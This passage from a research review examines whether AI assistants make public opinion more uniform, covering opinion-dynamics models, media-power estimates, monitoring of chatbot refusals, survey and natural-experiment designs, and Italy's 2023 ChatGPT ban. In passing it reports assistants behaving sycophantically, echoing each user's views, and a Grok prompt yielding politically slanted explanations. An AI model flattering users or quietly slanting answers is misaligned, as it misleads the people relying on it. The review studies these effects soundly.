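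These results concern the average opinion, but the same equations also describe the spread, which depends on who listens to whom. If everyone listens to the whole population equally, the AI changes what everyone hears by the same amount, so the spread stays the same. Suppose instead that two equal camps start with average opinions of 0.25 and 0.75, and people give 90% of their attention to their own camp and 10% to the other. With θ = 0.3 and no AI, conversation narrows the gap between the averages from 0.5 to 0.34. If the AI edits with e = 0.1, the gap narrows further, to 0.30, because each camp hears a more moderate version of its own views. The AI does not change the differences within each camp.

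Editing would therefore narrow opinion mostly by weakening the influence of like-minded friends. The simulations could not show this well because they assigned starting opinions to users at random, so like-minded users were not clustered together. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that their evidence on opinion change comes entirely from the model and that a large study of real users is still needed.

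Two of their findings apply more directly to assistants. People who never use AI still read their friends' AI-edited posts, so their opinions move as well, and comparing users with non-users would miss part of the effect. The direction of the bias can also depend on a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked Grok to explain 78 posts about abortion, using the prompt from X's "Explain this post" feature. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favor of abortion rights. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the line of the prompt that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives".

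### When the assistant learns from its users

The models so far treat the assistant's position as fixed, but companies retrain assistants on new text, much of which may come from people who write with AI. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares three kinds of writing assistant. Its model covers style, such as word choice and sentence structure, and explicitly excludes opinions, but its equations are close enough to those above to suggest what might happen to opinions too.

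If everyone uses the same unchanging model, each writer's style settles at (1 − k)r + kq, where r is the writer's preferred style, q is the model's style, and k is how strongly the writer conforms. This matches the result for fading shifts, with k = λ/(λ + d). Variety disappears if everyone conforms fully (k = 1), but only shrinks if people keep some attachment to their own style.

If the company retrains the shared model on what its users write, the common style moves toward theirs. When everyone conforms equally, retraining changes where the writers gather but not how far apart they are. When some conform less than others, those who conform least influence the result most. Suppose one writer prefers to use a phrase in 20% of their texts and another in 80%. The first moves halfway from their preference to the model's rate, and the second doesn't move at all. The model settles at 60%, the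 first writer at 40%, and the second stays at 80%. With opinions, this would let a stubborn minority that writes a lot pull the assistant, and then everyone else, in its direction.

Personalized models, which learn partly from each user's own writing, can leave lasting differences between people. An assistant with a long memory might likewise keep people's opinions different. The drawback is that it would repeat each person's views back to them, much as a sycophantic assistant does.

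Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people may choose to conform more than is good for them collectively. Each writer benefits from clear, conventional prose, but the loss of variety affects everyone else. Similarly, someone who adopts an assistant's view of a ballot measure saves an evening of reading, but the community loses one independent judgment.

### How much attention assistants command

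The variance model needs a value for the pull, and research on media power offers one way to estimate it. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) defines a news company's power as its ability to get voters to elect a candidate they would reject if reporting were unbiased. The measure is based on the company's attention share, which is the fraction of a voter's attention that goes to the company, averaged over all voters. A voter who follows four sources gives each a quarter of their attention.

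In the simplest version, each voter remembers one news item from the sources they follow. An owner with attention share a reports only items that favor candidate A. Suppose candidate B deserves a fraction σ of the vote. B's actual share is then (1 − a)σ, because voters who remember an item from the biased owner choose A. A wins as long as (1 − a)σ is below one half, so the largest lead the owner can overturn, 2σ − 1, is

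a / (1 − a)

This is a worst case because it assumes that the owner cares only about politics and that voters neither notice the bias nor switch to another source. In 2012, the index for News Corp, the owner of Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, was 0.221, so in the worst case News Corp could have overturned a lead of 22 percentage points. The industry was not concentrated by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which was 545 for radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for the daily press. Many companies served the market, but most voters used only a few sources.

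*Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay by Prat for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example of why audience size can mislead. Two television channels each have 10 million viewers in a country of 20 million. The first channel's viewers watch nothing else, so its share of the country's attention is 50%. The second channel's viewers also use other sources, so its share is 18.75%. British regulators used attention shares in 2017, when 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky. The two Murdoch companies would together have had about 10% of the public's attention to news, and the competition authority recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News.

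AI assistants are the opposite case, with a very concentrated market but little of the public's attention. One in five UK adults use AI tools to keep up with the news, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), a summary of the British media regulator's annual survey. The average adult sees about 12 news sources a month (Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news* (2026)). If AI users also had 12 sources each and gave them equal attention, all assistants together would have an attention share of 0.2/12, or about 1.7%. Even a company that owned every assistant could, in the worst case, overturn a lead of only about 1.7 points.

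This estimate could be too high or too low. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) explains that the survey behind it counts anything people came across in the past month, even by accident, so some people counted as AI users may barely use AI for news. However, dividing by the average number of sources understates the influence of each source on people who have few. If one person splits their attention equally among 2 sources and another among 22, each source gets 27% of a person's attention on average, whereas dividing by the average of 12 sources gives 8%. If AI users varied that much, assistants' share of attention would be about 5%. Assistants may also influence how much attention people pay to other sources, for example when someone asks whether a newspaper is reliable.

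Most voters are harder to sway than the worst case assumes. Using DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate of the effect of Fox News in 2000, Prat calculated that a biased source could sway 8.5% of voters. For the average user, λ is roughly the assistant's share of that user's attention times 8.5%. For a user with 12 sources, λ is 0.7%, and if a fifth of the public used assistants, the variance of opinion would fall by about 0.3%, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect.

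The result changes if assistants replace other sources. If 40% of adults used an assistant as one of only three sources, its attention share would be about 13% and Prat's index would be 0.15, the same as for Comcast, the owner of NBC, in 2012. The variance of opinion would fall by about 2%. By Prat's calculation, Martin and Yurukoglu's larger estimates for Fox News imply an effect about six times as strong, which would make the fall around 12%. These figures assume that an assistant influences people about as much as a partisan channel does, which probably overstates the influence of one that tries to be balanced.

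### What the media evidence predicts

The history of newspapers, broadcasting and feeds suggests several predictions about assistants. Each depends on a condition that may or may not hold.

| Prediction | Condition | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions converge most among people with few other sources | The assistant gives them the same answers as everyone else | Network radio in small towns |
| People far from the assistant's position move further than people close to it | They keep using it | Immigrant families and network radio |
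| When a company changes its assistant's political answers, users' opinions follow and few users leave | Politics is a minor reason for using the assistant | Local stations after Sinclair's purchases |
| Opinions become more alike within each party but further apart between parties | Rival assistants have recognizably different politics, and users choose accordingly | Cable news |
| Opinions become more alike within countries but not between them | Different assistants or sources dominate in different countries | Basque-language radio |
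| Starting to use an assistant changes opinions more than giving it up | Early answers change which sources people trust | The algorithmic feed on X |
| Answers influence users less when users know which way they lean | Users can recognize the slant | Newspaper endorsements |

Some of these predictions can't hold together in the same population. If the first holds because everyone gets similar answers, the fourth should fail, because people would have little to sort themselves by. The main assistants are currently similar, which makes the first more likely, but a successful assistant with a clear political identity would raise the odds of the fourth.

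The third prediction rests on American viewers who hardly reacted to a change of owner, but Italian viewers reacted more. Prat cites research finding that state television suddenly changed its coverage when Silvio Berlusconi came to power, and a minority of viewers switched channels. Berlusconi was prime minister and already owned the country's main private channels, so the change was easier to notice than a new owner at a local station. A company that announced a political change to its assistant would probably lose more users than one that quietly changed the system prompt.

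The evidence for the last prediction comes from newspapers. According to Prat's summary, one study found that the opening or closing of partisan papers in the United States between 1869 and 2004 had no measurable effect on the parties' vote shares. Another found that a paper's endorsement of a candidate influenced readers only as far as they found it credible. Newspaper readers often knew their paper's politics and could allow for them. Assistant users may be less able to do this. In writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most participants thought that slanted suggestions were balanced.

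Testing the second prediction requires a control group of similar non-users, because extreme survey answers tend to become milder anyway. The prediction would fail if people reject an assistant's answers when they are too far from their own views. People at moderate distances would then move most, and the extremes would remain while the middle became more crowded.

### The case that the effects will be small

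Many political scientists doubt that AI assistants will change public opinion much. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform how people understand politics. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and they think lasting, large-scale change in public opinion will be hard to achieve. Two of the four, Brendan Nyhan and Yamil Velez, also worked on experiments that found little effect from social media feeds and from covert AI persuasion.

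The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news each week, compared with 7% of people who get news just once a day. The people who consult assistants most therefore tend to have many other sources, which keeps the assistants' influence small. Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but 44% of those who use them do. That gap may exist because people who already trust chatbots choose to use them, so trust may not rise much as use spreads.

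The variance model leads to a similar conclusion. With a plausible pull, today's audience and shifts that fade within weeks, the standard deviation of opinion would fall by a couple of per cent at most. Ordinary events, such as a recession or an election campaign, can easily change it by more.

The first reply is that a small fall in the SD removes a larger share of unusual opinions. If opinions follow a bell curve and the SD falls by 2%, as in the first example, the share of people more than two of the original SDs from the average drops from 4.6% to 4.1%, a fall of about a tenth. The share more than three SDs away falls by about a sixth. A population could therefore lose a noticeable part of its dissent while the SD barely changed.

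An assistant can also homogenize opinion while reinforcing existing habits, if it gives each user the typical opinion of their own party. In the example from the beginning, with party averages of 4 and 6 and an SD of 2 inside each party, a pull of 0.05 toward each person's own party average would reduce the within-party variance from 4 to 3.61 and leave the gap between the parties unchanged.

The sceptics' argument is also strongest for campaigns, where each side's persuasion offsets the other's. If the main assistants share a default, no rival assistant offsets it. This matters only if the default influences opinion, and there is little evidence that it does on political matters. Habits can also change. Network radio's effects on immigrant families were barely visible after a few years but large after a decade, and the audience for news from chatbots is still growing.

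*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes an exception for governments that control the development of AI and could build their preferred narratives into it. Such a government could also block foreign assistants and restrict the press. Users would then have few other sources and no rival assistant to switch to, and they would keep getting the same answers, which would stop the shifts in their opinions from fading. In the model, even a weak pull narrows opinion a great deal under these conditions.

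## Tracking answers and opinions over time

Testing the predictions about assistants requires dated records of both what assistants answered and what people thought, because the same survey results can fit very different effects. Suppose an assistant's users move from 4 to 4.3 on a migration question scored from 0 to 10, while similar non-users stay at 4. If the assistant's answers were at 5 during that time, the pull λ was 0.3. If they were at 10, λ was 0.05, and if they were at 3, the users moved away from the assistant.

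Pollsters have asked some of the same opinion questions for decades, so part of the second record already exists. Almost nobody kept the first.

### Why old answers are lost

Metaxa and Engler use the acronym DEEP to sum up why assistants' answers are hard to track: assistants are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized. They are dynamic because a company can adjust a model or its system prompt without telling anyone, and a model with web access draws on pages that also change. Their answers are ephemeral. Google's AI summary disappears when the reader closes the page, and only the company and the user may hold a copy of a chat. The models are embedded in larger products with filters that can block a question or an answer, so one model can behave differently in two apps. Assistants also personalize answers through memory and saved preferences, so two users may get different answers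 to the same question.

Researchers have to question an assistant while it is in use, because questioning the old model years later is a poor substitute. Companies retire models, and even when anyone can download one, as with DeepSeek's, the download does not include the system prompt, filters or web pages the assistant used at the time.

### Archives of what assistants answer

Metaxa and Engler propose continuous monitoring, in which researchers put the same questions to the main assistants every day or week and keep the answers. Their example is AI Watchman, which *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The team took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list, added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and matched all of them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They then told each model to repeat each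 page and counted how often it refused. Metaxa and Engler describe the queries as weekly, but in the 2025 version a round took about ten days, so the chat models ran every two weeks and only OpenAI's separate moderation filter ran weekly.

Refusal rates were low overall, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but they could change suddenly. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the first week of September, as the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing two of ten pages on abortion, up from none. Its rate returned to normal a week later. OpenAI did not announce a change in either case, and the timing alone does not show that politics caused the changes.

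Chance could also produce such a jump, so Dai and colleagues repeated some of the prompts 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused the page "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in any of the regular rounds. One query per round can therefore miss a refusal that is more likely than not. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 20 repeats, an estimated refusal rate of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a jump from 20% to 60% but not one from 70% to 80%.

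Researchers also learn little about an assistant's positions by counting its refusals. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat an English page about Taiwan. In April it answered, but called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A refusal count would record this as greater openness. Newer models increasingly offer a summary or an edited version where older ones refused outright, so an archive needs the full text of each answer.

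Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, kept full answers from 12 models during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They wrote 573 questions, each in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat", and queried the models almost every day from July 23 to November 12. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. The team paid $33,482, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, and published the data.

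The design helps separate changes in a model from changes in the news. Answers to some questions, such as how the election process works, should have stayed the same throughout the campaign, while answers to others, such as which candidate voters trusted on an issue, could change with events. Most of the models had no web access, so a lasting change in their answers could not have come from the news. To find such changes, the researchers turned each answer into an embedding and tracked its distance from that question's average over the whole period.

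The researchers found sudden, lasting shifts on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The last one matches an update to GPT-4o, but nobody has explained the other two. The September 3 shift appeared in several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is odd for rival companies. The version of Perplexity's model in the study also changed that day, so the cause may be in the researchers' own software, though they do not report one there. The shift could be trivial, because embeddings register changes in wording as well as changes in position. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict vote shares by saying that this was not possible, and afterward it more often began with an apology.

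Cen and colleagues queried the models through developer interfaces (APIs) because the chatbots limited the number of questions and adapted to past chats, so a clean test would have required new accounts every day. Their archive therefore leaves out much of what ordinary users saw, and a length limit cut off some answers. They also saved Google's search results for the same questions, so the models' answers can be compared with what people might otherwise have read.

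An archive for studying opinion would need to combine these methods. It would hold repeated, complete answers from the consumer versions of the main assistants, including answers given to test accounts with different political histories. Researchers would then score each answer's position on the same scales that surveys use. The cost is modest by social science standards. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs of their three models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, so running everything 20 times would cost roughly $224,000 to $286,000. Metaxa and Engler also want legal protection for such work, because social media companies have sometimes taken researchers to court.

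### Surveys of the public and surveys of the same people

Polls can follow opinion in two ways. A repeated cross-section questions a new random sample each time, and a panel returns to the same people. Suppose four people represent the whole public and score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on some question, for a variance of 5. Two years later a new sample scores 3, 5, 5 and 7, for a variance of 2, so opinion has become more alike. Everyone may have moved one point toward the middle, as we would expect if an assistant whose answers sit at 5 were drawing people toward that score. Or the two people in the middle may have done that while the person at 2 moved to 7 and the person at 8 moved to 3, which a pull toward 5 could not cause. Only a panel can distinguish these possibilities, because it records how each person's answer changed.

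Opinion may also shift because the population has changed. Ashton Anderson and Isaac Waller analyzed 5.1 billion Reddit comments from 2005 to 2018 and found that political polarization on the site rose sharply in 2016. According to the University of Toronto's *Influx of right-wing users led to much greater Reddit polarization*, some existing users became more polarized, but most of the change came from new users who were already further to the right when they joined. In a national survey, young adults replace people who have died, and a generation that grew up with assistants could differ from its grandparents for many reasons unrelated to assistants.

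Panels can become less representative over time. People drop out, and those with little interest in politics probably do so first, which distorts the spread of opinion among those who remain. Being asked about politics every few months may also make people think about it more. The best design uses a panel to see whose opinions changed and a fresh cross-section of the public to check that the panel is still representative.

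A panel can estimate the pull directly. Let xᵢ be a person's first answer, Δxᵢ the change by the next survey, m the assistant's position from the archive, and Uᵢ equal to 1 for people who used an assistant in between and 0 for others. Then

Δxᵢ = α + γUᵢ + (β + λUᵢ)(m − xᵢ) + εᵢ

α is a shift common to everyone, γ is an extra shift common to all users, and εᵢ is chance variation. β measures how far non-users move toward m, which includes the tendency of extreme answers to be milder the next time people are asked. Suppose m is 5, and α and γ are zero. If non-users who began at 9 move 0.8 points toward 5 and users who began at 9 move 1 point, then β is 0.2 and λ is 0.05.

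Several existing surveys could supply data on opinions. The General Social Survey has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972, and the European Social Survey has questioned new samples in many countries since 2002. The Cooperative Election Study interviews tens of thousands of Americans at a time, enough to track opinions held by only a few per cent. The British Election Study's panel has followed people online since 2014, and the Dutch LISS panel, which recruits households at random, has run since 2007. To be useful here, each survey would need a fixed set of questions about assistants.

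| Question | Use |
|---|---|
| Which assistant do you use most, and how often did you ask it about politics in the past week? | Matches people to the archived answers |
| When did you first use one? | Separates opinions before and after |
| How often did you read an AI summary above search results? | Finds people who never chose to consult an assistant |
| Does it remember past chats, and have you told it what viewpoint to take? | Separates default answers from tailored ones |
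| Which other news sources did you use in the past week? | Tests whether people with few other sources converge most |
| Have you asked it about this issue? | Links use to a particular opinion |

Survey questions have to keep the same wording from year to year. Differences in wording already make polls on AI and news hard to compare, and the effect of new wording could easily be mistaken for a change in habits.

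### Adding the chats themselves

People often misremember how often they asked an assistant something, and most deny that it influenced them. Donated chat logs avoid both problems. A survey respondent downloads their history from the assistant, and software on their computer removes names and picks out the political conversations. The respondent checks what is left and decides whether to send it. Researchers then score the political position of each answer and link it to the respondent's survey responses through an anonymous code.

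With the logs, researchers can replace the single position m with the position each user actually encountered. They can also estimate s, the degree of sycophancy, directly as the slope of the answers against users' earlier survey responses. For example, if people at 2 receive answers averaging 4.4 and people at 8 receive answers averaging 5.6, the answers differ by 1.2 points and the users by 6, so s is 0.2 and the common position is 5.

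This works only if donors have many conversations, because only a small share of chats are about politics. People who agree to donate their chats may differ from those who refuse, and some will delete the chats that matter most. AI summaries in search leave no history to donate, so researchers would need a browser extension like the ones that recorded feeds on X.

### What changes in writing can reveal

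Text is a tempting substitute for surveys because millions of dated examples already exist. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analyzed over 880,000 texts in a study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They tracked changes over time in Reddit short stories, local news articles, and abstracts of computer science papers. They scored the complexity of each text and calculated how much the scores varied each month from January 2018.

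After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance in complexity trended downward among the abstracts, stories and news articles. It was already falling among the abstracts, where the decline became almost three times as steep. A higher share of AI-written texts helped predict a later drop in variety for the abstracts and stories, but not for the news articles. The result for stories is shaky because it relies on a 20-month delay and the data end two years after the release.

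In a separate experiment, Sourati and colleagues had three AI models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The variance in the texts' complexity usually fell by between a fifth and a half. Their meaning barely changed, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 in similarity to the originals. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarizes the whole analysis as a change in style "without changing the overall meaning", but only the experiment measured meaning. Whether stories and articles came to express more similar ideas after 2022 remains untested.

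Even the experiment's result is weak evidence about opinions, because "I support the ban" and "I oppose the ban" can have very similar embeddings. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that models told to preserve a writer's meaning still shifted the opinion in the text.

Style can also mislead in the other direction. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess writers' traits from their text, and found that AI rewriting made it more likely to label Republicans as Democrats. Someone who tracked party support by writing style would then see Republican support appear to fall, even though only the wording had changed. Similarly, two people who use an assistant to edit their letters to a newspaper may sound alike while holding opposite views.

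### The largest political forum on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) examined 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics and found divergence rather than convergence. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier, and scored the slant of each comment from its phrases, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did with newspapers.

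Compared with the year before, comments by liberal authors moved 0.003 to the left after the release and those by conservative authors moved 0.003 to the right, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most comments are close to zero, so even this small shift would put a typical comment among the most extreme 30% on its side. The change was concentrated among less active authors, whose comments also became longer and more predictable, as AI-written text tends to be. Replies that seemed AI-assisted tended to take the side of the post they answered, which is consistent with sycophancy. Hostile language declined slightly, even in comments that seemed to be written by people.

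Wang and colleagues tested false release dates three weeks earlier, at the midterm elections, and six months and a year earlier. They did not find the same polarization at any of these dates, which counts against the election as the cause. They also caution that changes in what people posted don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

The identification of AI-written comments is doubtful. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, although nine of the study's twelve months came before ChatGPT's release. Comments averaged 34 words, which gives the detector little to judge by.

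A larger problem is how the study sorted authors. Wang and colleagues labeled people liberal or conservative from their comments between June and November 2021, and the last three of those months are also the "before" period of the comparison year. Suppose an author's usual score is −0.002, but by chance their comments in those three months averaged −0.005. The following winter they return to −0.002, a move of 0.003 to the right. A year later, their score is −0.002 both before and after ChatGPT's release. Subtracting the first change from the second gives −0.003, so ChatGPT seems to have made the author more liberal, although their usual score never changed.

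The same arithmetic would make conservatives seem more conservative. The distortion would be largest for people with few comments, whose averages are noisiest, and would appear immediately at the end of November. The reported effect has both features. Labeling authors only by their comments before September 2021 would remove the problem. Until someone does that, the finding of wider divisions is weak evidence. The decline in hostility does not depend on the labels in the same way.

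### What can imitate convergence

Surveys measure opinion more directly than text does, but the spread of survey answers can also shrink when opinions haven't converged. This can happen because answer scales have ends. Suppose three people's opinions are at 6, 8 and 10, and each moves up by 2. Their true positions are now 8, 10 and 12, but on a scale that stops at 10, their answers are 8, 10 and 10. The variance of the answers falls from 2.7 to 0.9, although the people are as far apart as before. Surveys can avoid this by asking several questions of increasing strength, such as whether to restrict, tax or ban something, so that few people agree or disagree with all of them. Researchers should also check that both ends of the distribution have moved inward.

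Learning can have a similar effect. A person who knows little about an issue may answer 4 one day and 7 the next, while someone who has read about it answers more consistently. If real opinions have a variance of 4 and assistants reduce the variance of this random error from 1 to 0.5, the total variance falls by 10% without real opinions moving closer together. The smaller error would also distort the panel estimate of λ, since users' extreme answers would move back toward the middle less than those of non-users.

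Three surveys of the same people can separate the two parts. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on, the share of the variance that reflects real opinion is

r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If the correlation is 0.72 between neighboring surveys and 0.648 between the first and last, real differences in opinion account for 80% of the total variance. Multiplying the total variance by this share gives the variance of real opinions, which researchers can compare across years. The formula assumes that the error is equally large in all three surveys, so the surveys should be close together, with a new set of three every few years.

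Some respondents now let an assistant fill in the survey, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot. This is a particular problem for research on homogenization, because it would make the answers more alike even if the public's opinions were not. If one response in ten came from an assistant that always chose the average answer, the variance would fall by 10%, more than twice the real effect in the first example of the previous section.

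Survey organizations can reduce the risk of AI-written answers by recruiting people at random instead of using volunteers paid per survey, and by interviewing a random part of the sample in person. If answers vary less online than in person, and the gap grows from year to year, AI-written answers are a likely reason. The share of in-person interviews has to stay constant, because people also answer differently when they talk to an interviewer.

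Even if users' opinions really do converge, the assistant may not be the cause. People who choose to use one tend to be younger and follow more news, and their opinions may already have been similar. A panel survey that began before they adopted an assistant can show whether they were. Researchers can also compare each new user with non-users of similar age, education and interest in politics who held similar opinions over several earlier surveys. They cannot match people on traits the surveys did not measure, such as openness to other views.

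Wars, recessions and campaigns can also change everyone's opinions at once, and sometimes the assistants' answers too. When GPT-5 began to refuse pages on abortion, the Texas bill was in the news, so either could have changed its users' views that week. The archive shows which assistants changed and on which issues. If the assistant mattered, its users' views on abortion should move more than those of a rival's users, whose assistant gave the same answers as before. On gun control, where neither assistant changed, they should move no more than the rival's users' views. But people choose their assistant, so the two groups may react differently to the same news. Bans and staggered launches offer a better comparison, because they determine who has an assistant for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions.

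## Natural experiments that could isolate the effect of assistants

Besides bans and staggered launches, researchers can use outages, new phone features and sudden changes to a model as natural experiments.

### Measuring a change in spread

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which researchers used to study Sinclair's purchases of television stations. Suppose a search engine adds AI summaries in country A but not in country B, and researchers ask people in both countries to rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 10.

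| | Average before | Average after | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (summaries arrive) | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Country B (no summaries) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The average rose by 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B, so the estimated effect of the summaries is 0.1, assuming the two averages would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

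The same subtraction works for spread. Logarithms suit it better than raw variances, because a pull toward one position shrinks the variance by a proportion, (1 − λ)², and not by a fixed amount. The effect on log variance is

(ln 4.3 − ln 5.0) − (ln 3.8 − ln 4.0) ≈ −0.10

so A's variance is about 9.5% lower than it would have been. A pull of 0.05 would do this if everyone in A read the summaries. The assumption is now that, without the summaries, the variance would have changed by the same percentage in both countries.

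The choice between raw and log variance can reverse the conclusion. If B's variance had gone from 2.0 to 1.6, the raw variance would have fallen more in A (0.7 against 0.4), suggesting that the summaries narrowed opinion. But A's variance fell by 14% and B's by 20%, which suggests the opposite. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved that, for averages, parallel trends hold on every scale essentially only if exposure was random in one part of the population and outcomes in the rest would have stayed stable without exposure. Few launches meet that condition, so the safest comparison is a country whose variance starts at about the same level.

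The spread of opinion can also change just because researchers survey the same people twice. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares people who took part in a deliberation with a control group who only answered the surveys. Across 71 questions, the median change in variance was a fall of 4.0% among participants and 6.8% in the control group. Without the control group, the deliberation would have seemed to narrow opinion. The control group's fall is also larger than the 3.9% that the variance model gives for an assistant used by 40% of the public with a pull of 0.05.

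### Comparing whole distributions

Opinion in two countries can lose the same amount of variance while the distributions change in different ways. *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models* (Athey and Imbens, 2002) develops a method called changes-in-changes, which estimates the entire distribution A would have had without the launch. Suppose someone in A answered 8 before the launch, when 85% of people in B answered 8 or lower. If the 85th percentile in B is 7.7 after the launch, the method predicts that the person in A would also have moved to 7.7. Repeating this for every answer in A gives a predicted distribution, and researchers can compare its variance, or the share of people at its extremes, with the results of the second poll.

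The method works even if the two countries start with very different opinions, and it does not depend on how researchers scale the answers. It assumes first that an answer depends only on a person's underlying leaning and the date, in the same way in both countries. It also assumes that the mix of leanings within each country stays the same between the polls. A French pension crisis would violate the first assumption, and a wave of migration would violate the second. Every opinion found in A must also occur in B. The basic version also requires continuous answers. On an eleven-point survey scale, thousands of people give the same answer, so the method gives a range of possible results.

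*A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes* (Fernández-Val, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2024) instead applies parallel trends to the share of people at or below each point on the scale. Suppose 10% of people in A are at 2 or lower before the launch, while in B that share drops from 20% to 15%. Subtracting the same 5 points from A's share predicts 5%. The paper first converts the shares to log-odds, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. With this method, the prediction is 7.3%. If the second poll finds 6%, the summaries appear to have protected fringe opinions under the first calculation and eroded them under the second. Neither assumption is obviously right, so researchers should report both results. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) extends the approach to launches that reach different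 places at different times.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's handling of personal data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. The authority announced the decision on March 31. It later offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met its conditions by April 30 (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*). Service returned on April 28 (Chan 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). The dispute was about privacy and came without warning, and neighboring countries kept their access.

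Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study programmers. They compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian users' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. Output here meant only the chance that a user published a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organization. Their total activity did not change.

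Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed over 36,000 users with a broader measure of output. Over the same two days, the chance that an Italian user produced anything rose by about 5%. It rose by about 10% among less experienced programmers and did not change systematically among experienced ones. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. Estimates of the same event's effect therefore include a large drop in the original paper, a small rise in its replacement and a small drop in *Beyond Code*, depending on the outcome, the sample and the number of weeks. Anyone studying opinion would have had a few surveys at best, rather than the record of every GitHub action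 that these researchers used.

Many Italians also bypassed the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped by 52 points on an index from 0 to 100. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymous network, rose by just under 10% over the week. Some of the people researchers would count as cut off were therefore still using ChatGPT, and they were probably the keenest users.

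A month-long ban in 2023 could not have revealed a change in opinion even if nobody had got round it. ChatGPT's training text went up to 2021, so it knew little about the politics of the day, and few people can have consulted it on the subject. Suppose, generously, that 10% of Italian adults did, that it had moved them 0.05 of the way toward its position, and that the whole shift vanished when the block began. The variance of Italian opinion would have risen by about 1%. If opinions follow a bell curve, a comparison of log variance based on four separate surveys of n people has a standard error of

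√(8/n)

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 1% change, pollsters would need about 650,000 people in each survey. If only half of the shift had faded by the end of the month, they would need four times as many. The ban came as a surprise, which made it a good experiment on GitHub but left pollsters no time to survey anyone beforehand.

### Launches of AI answers in search

Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, country by country. They started in the United States on May 14, 2024 and in a first group of other countries on August 15. On October 28, Google extended them to more than 100 countries (Venkatachary, 2024, *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*). Germany, Italy, Spain and six other European countries followed in late March 2025. In Belgium, the summaries were available only in English at first (Budaraju, 2025,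 *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe*), so Belgians who searched in Dutch or French could serve as a comparison group. By May 20, 2025, AI Overviews were available in most of the world (Budaraju, 2025, *AI Overviews are now available in over 200 countries and territories*).

France was the main exception. It got AI Overviews on July 22, 2026, together with AI Mode, a conversational version of search (PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap*, 2026). A Google executive, quoted by Thurrott, had blamed "regulatory uncertainty in France" for the delay. French law gives news publishers unusually strong claims to payment, which is unrelated to how varied French opinion is. Access depends on a person's location, whatever their account's country, so French residents could not get the summaries just by changing a setting.

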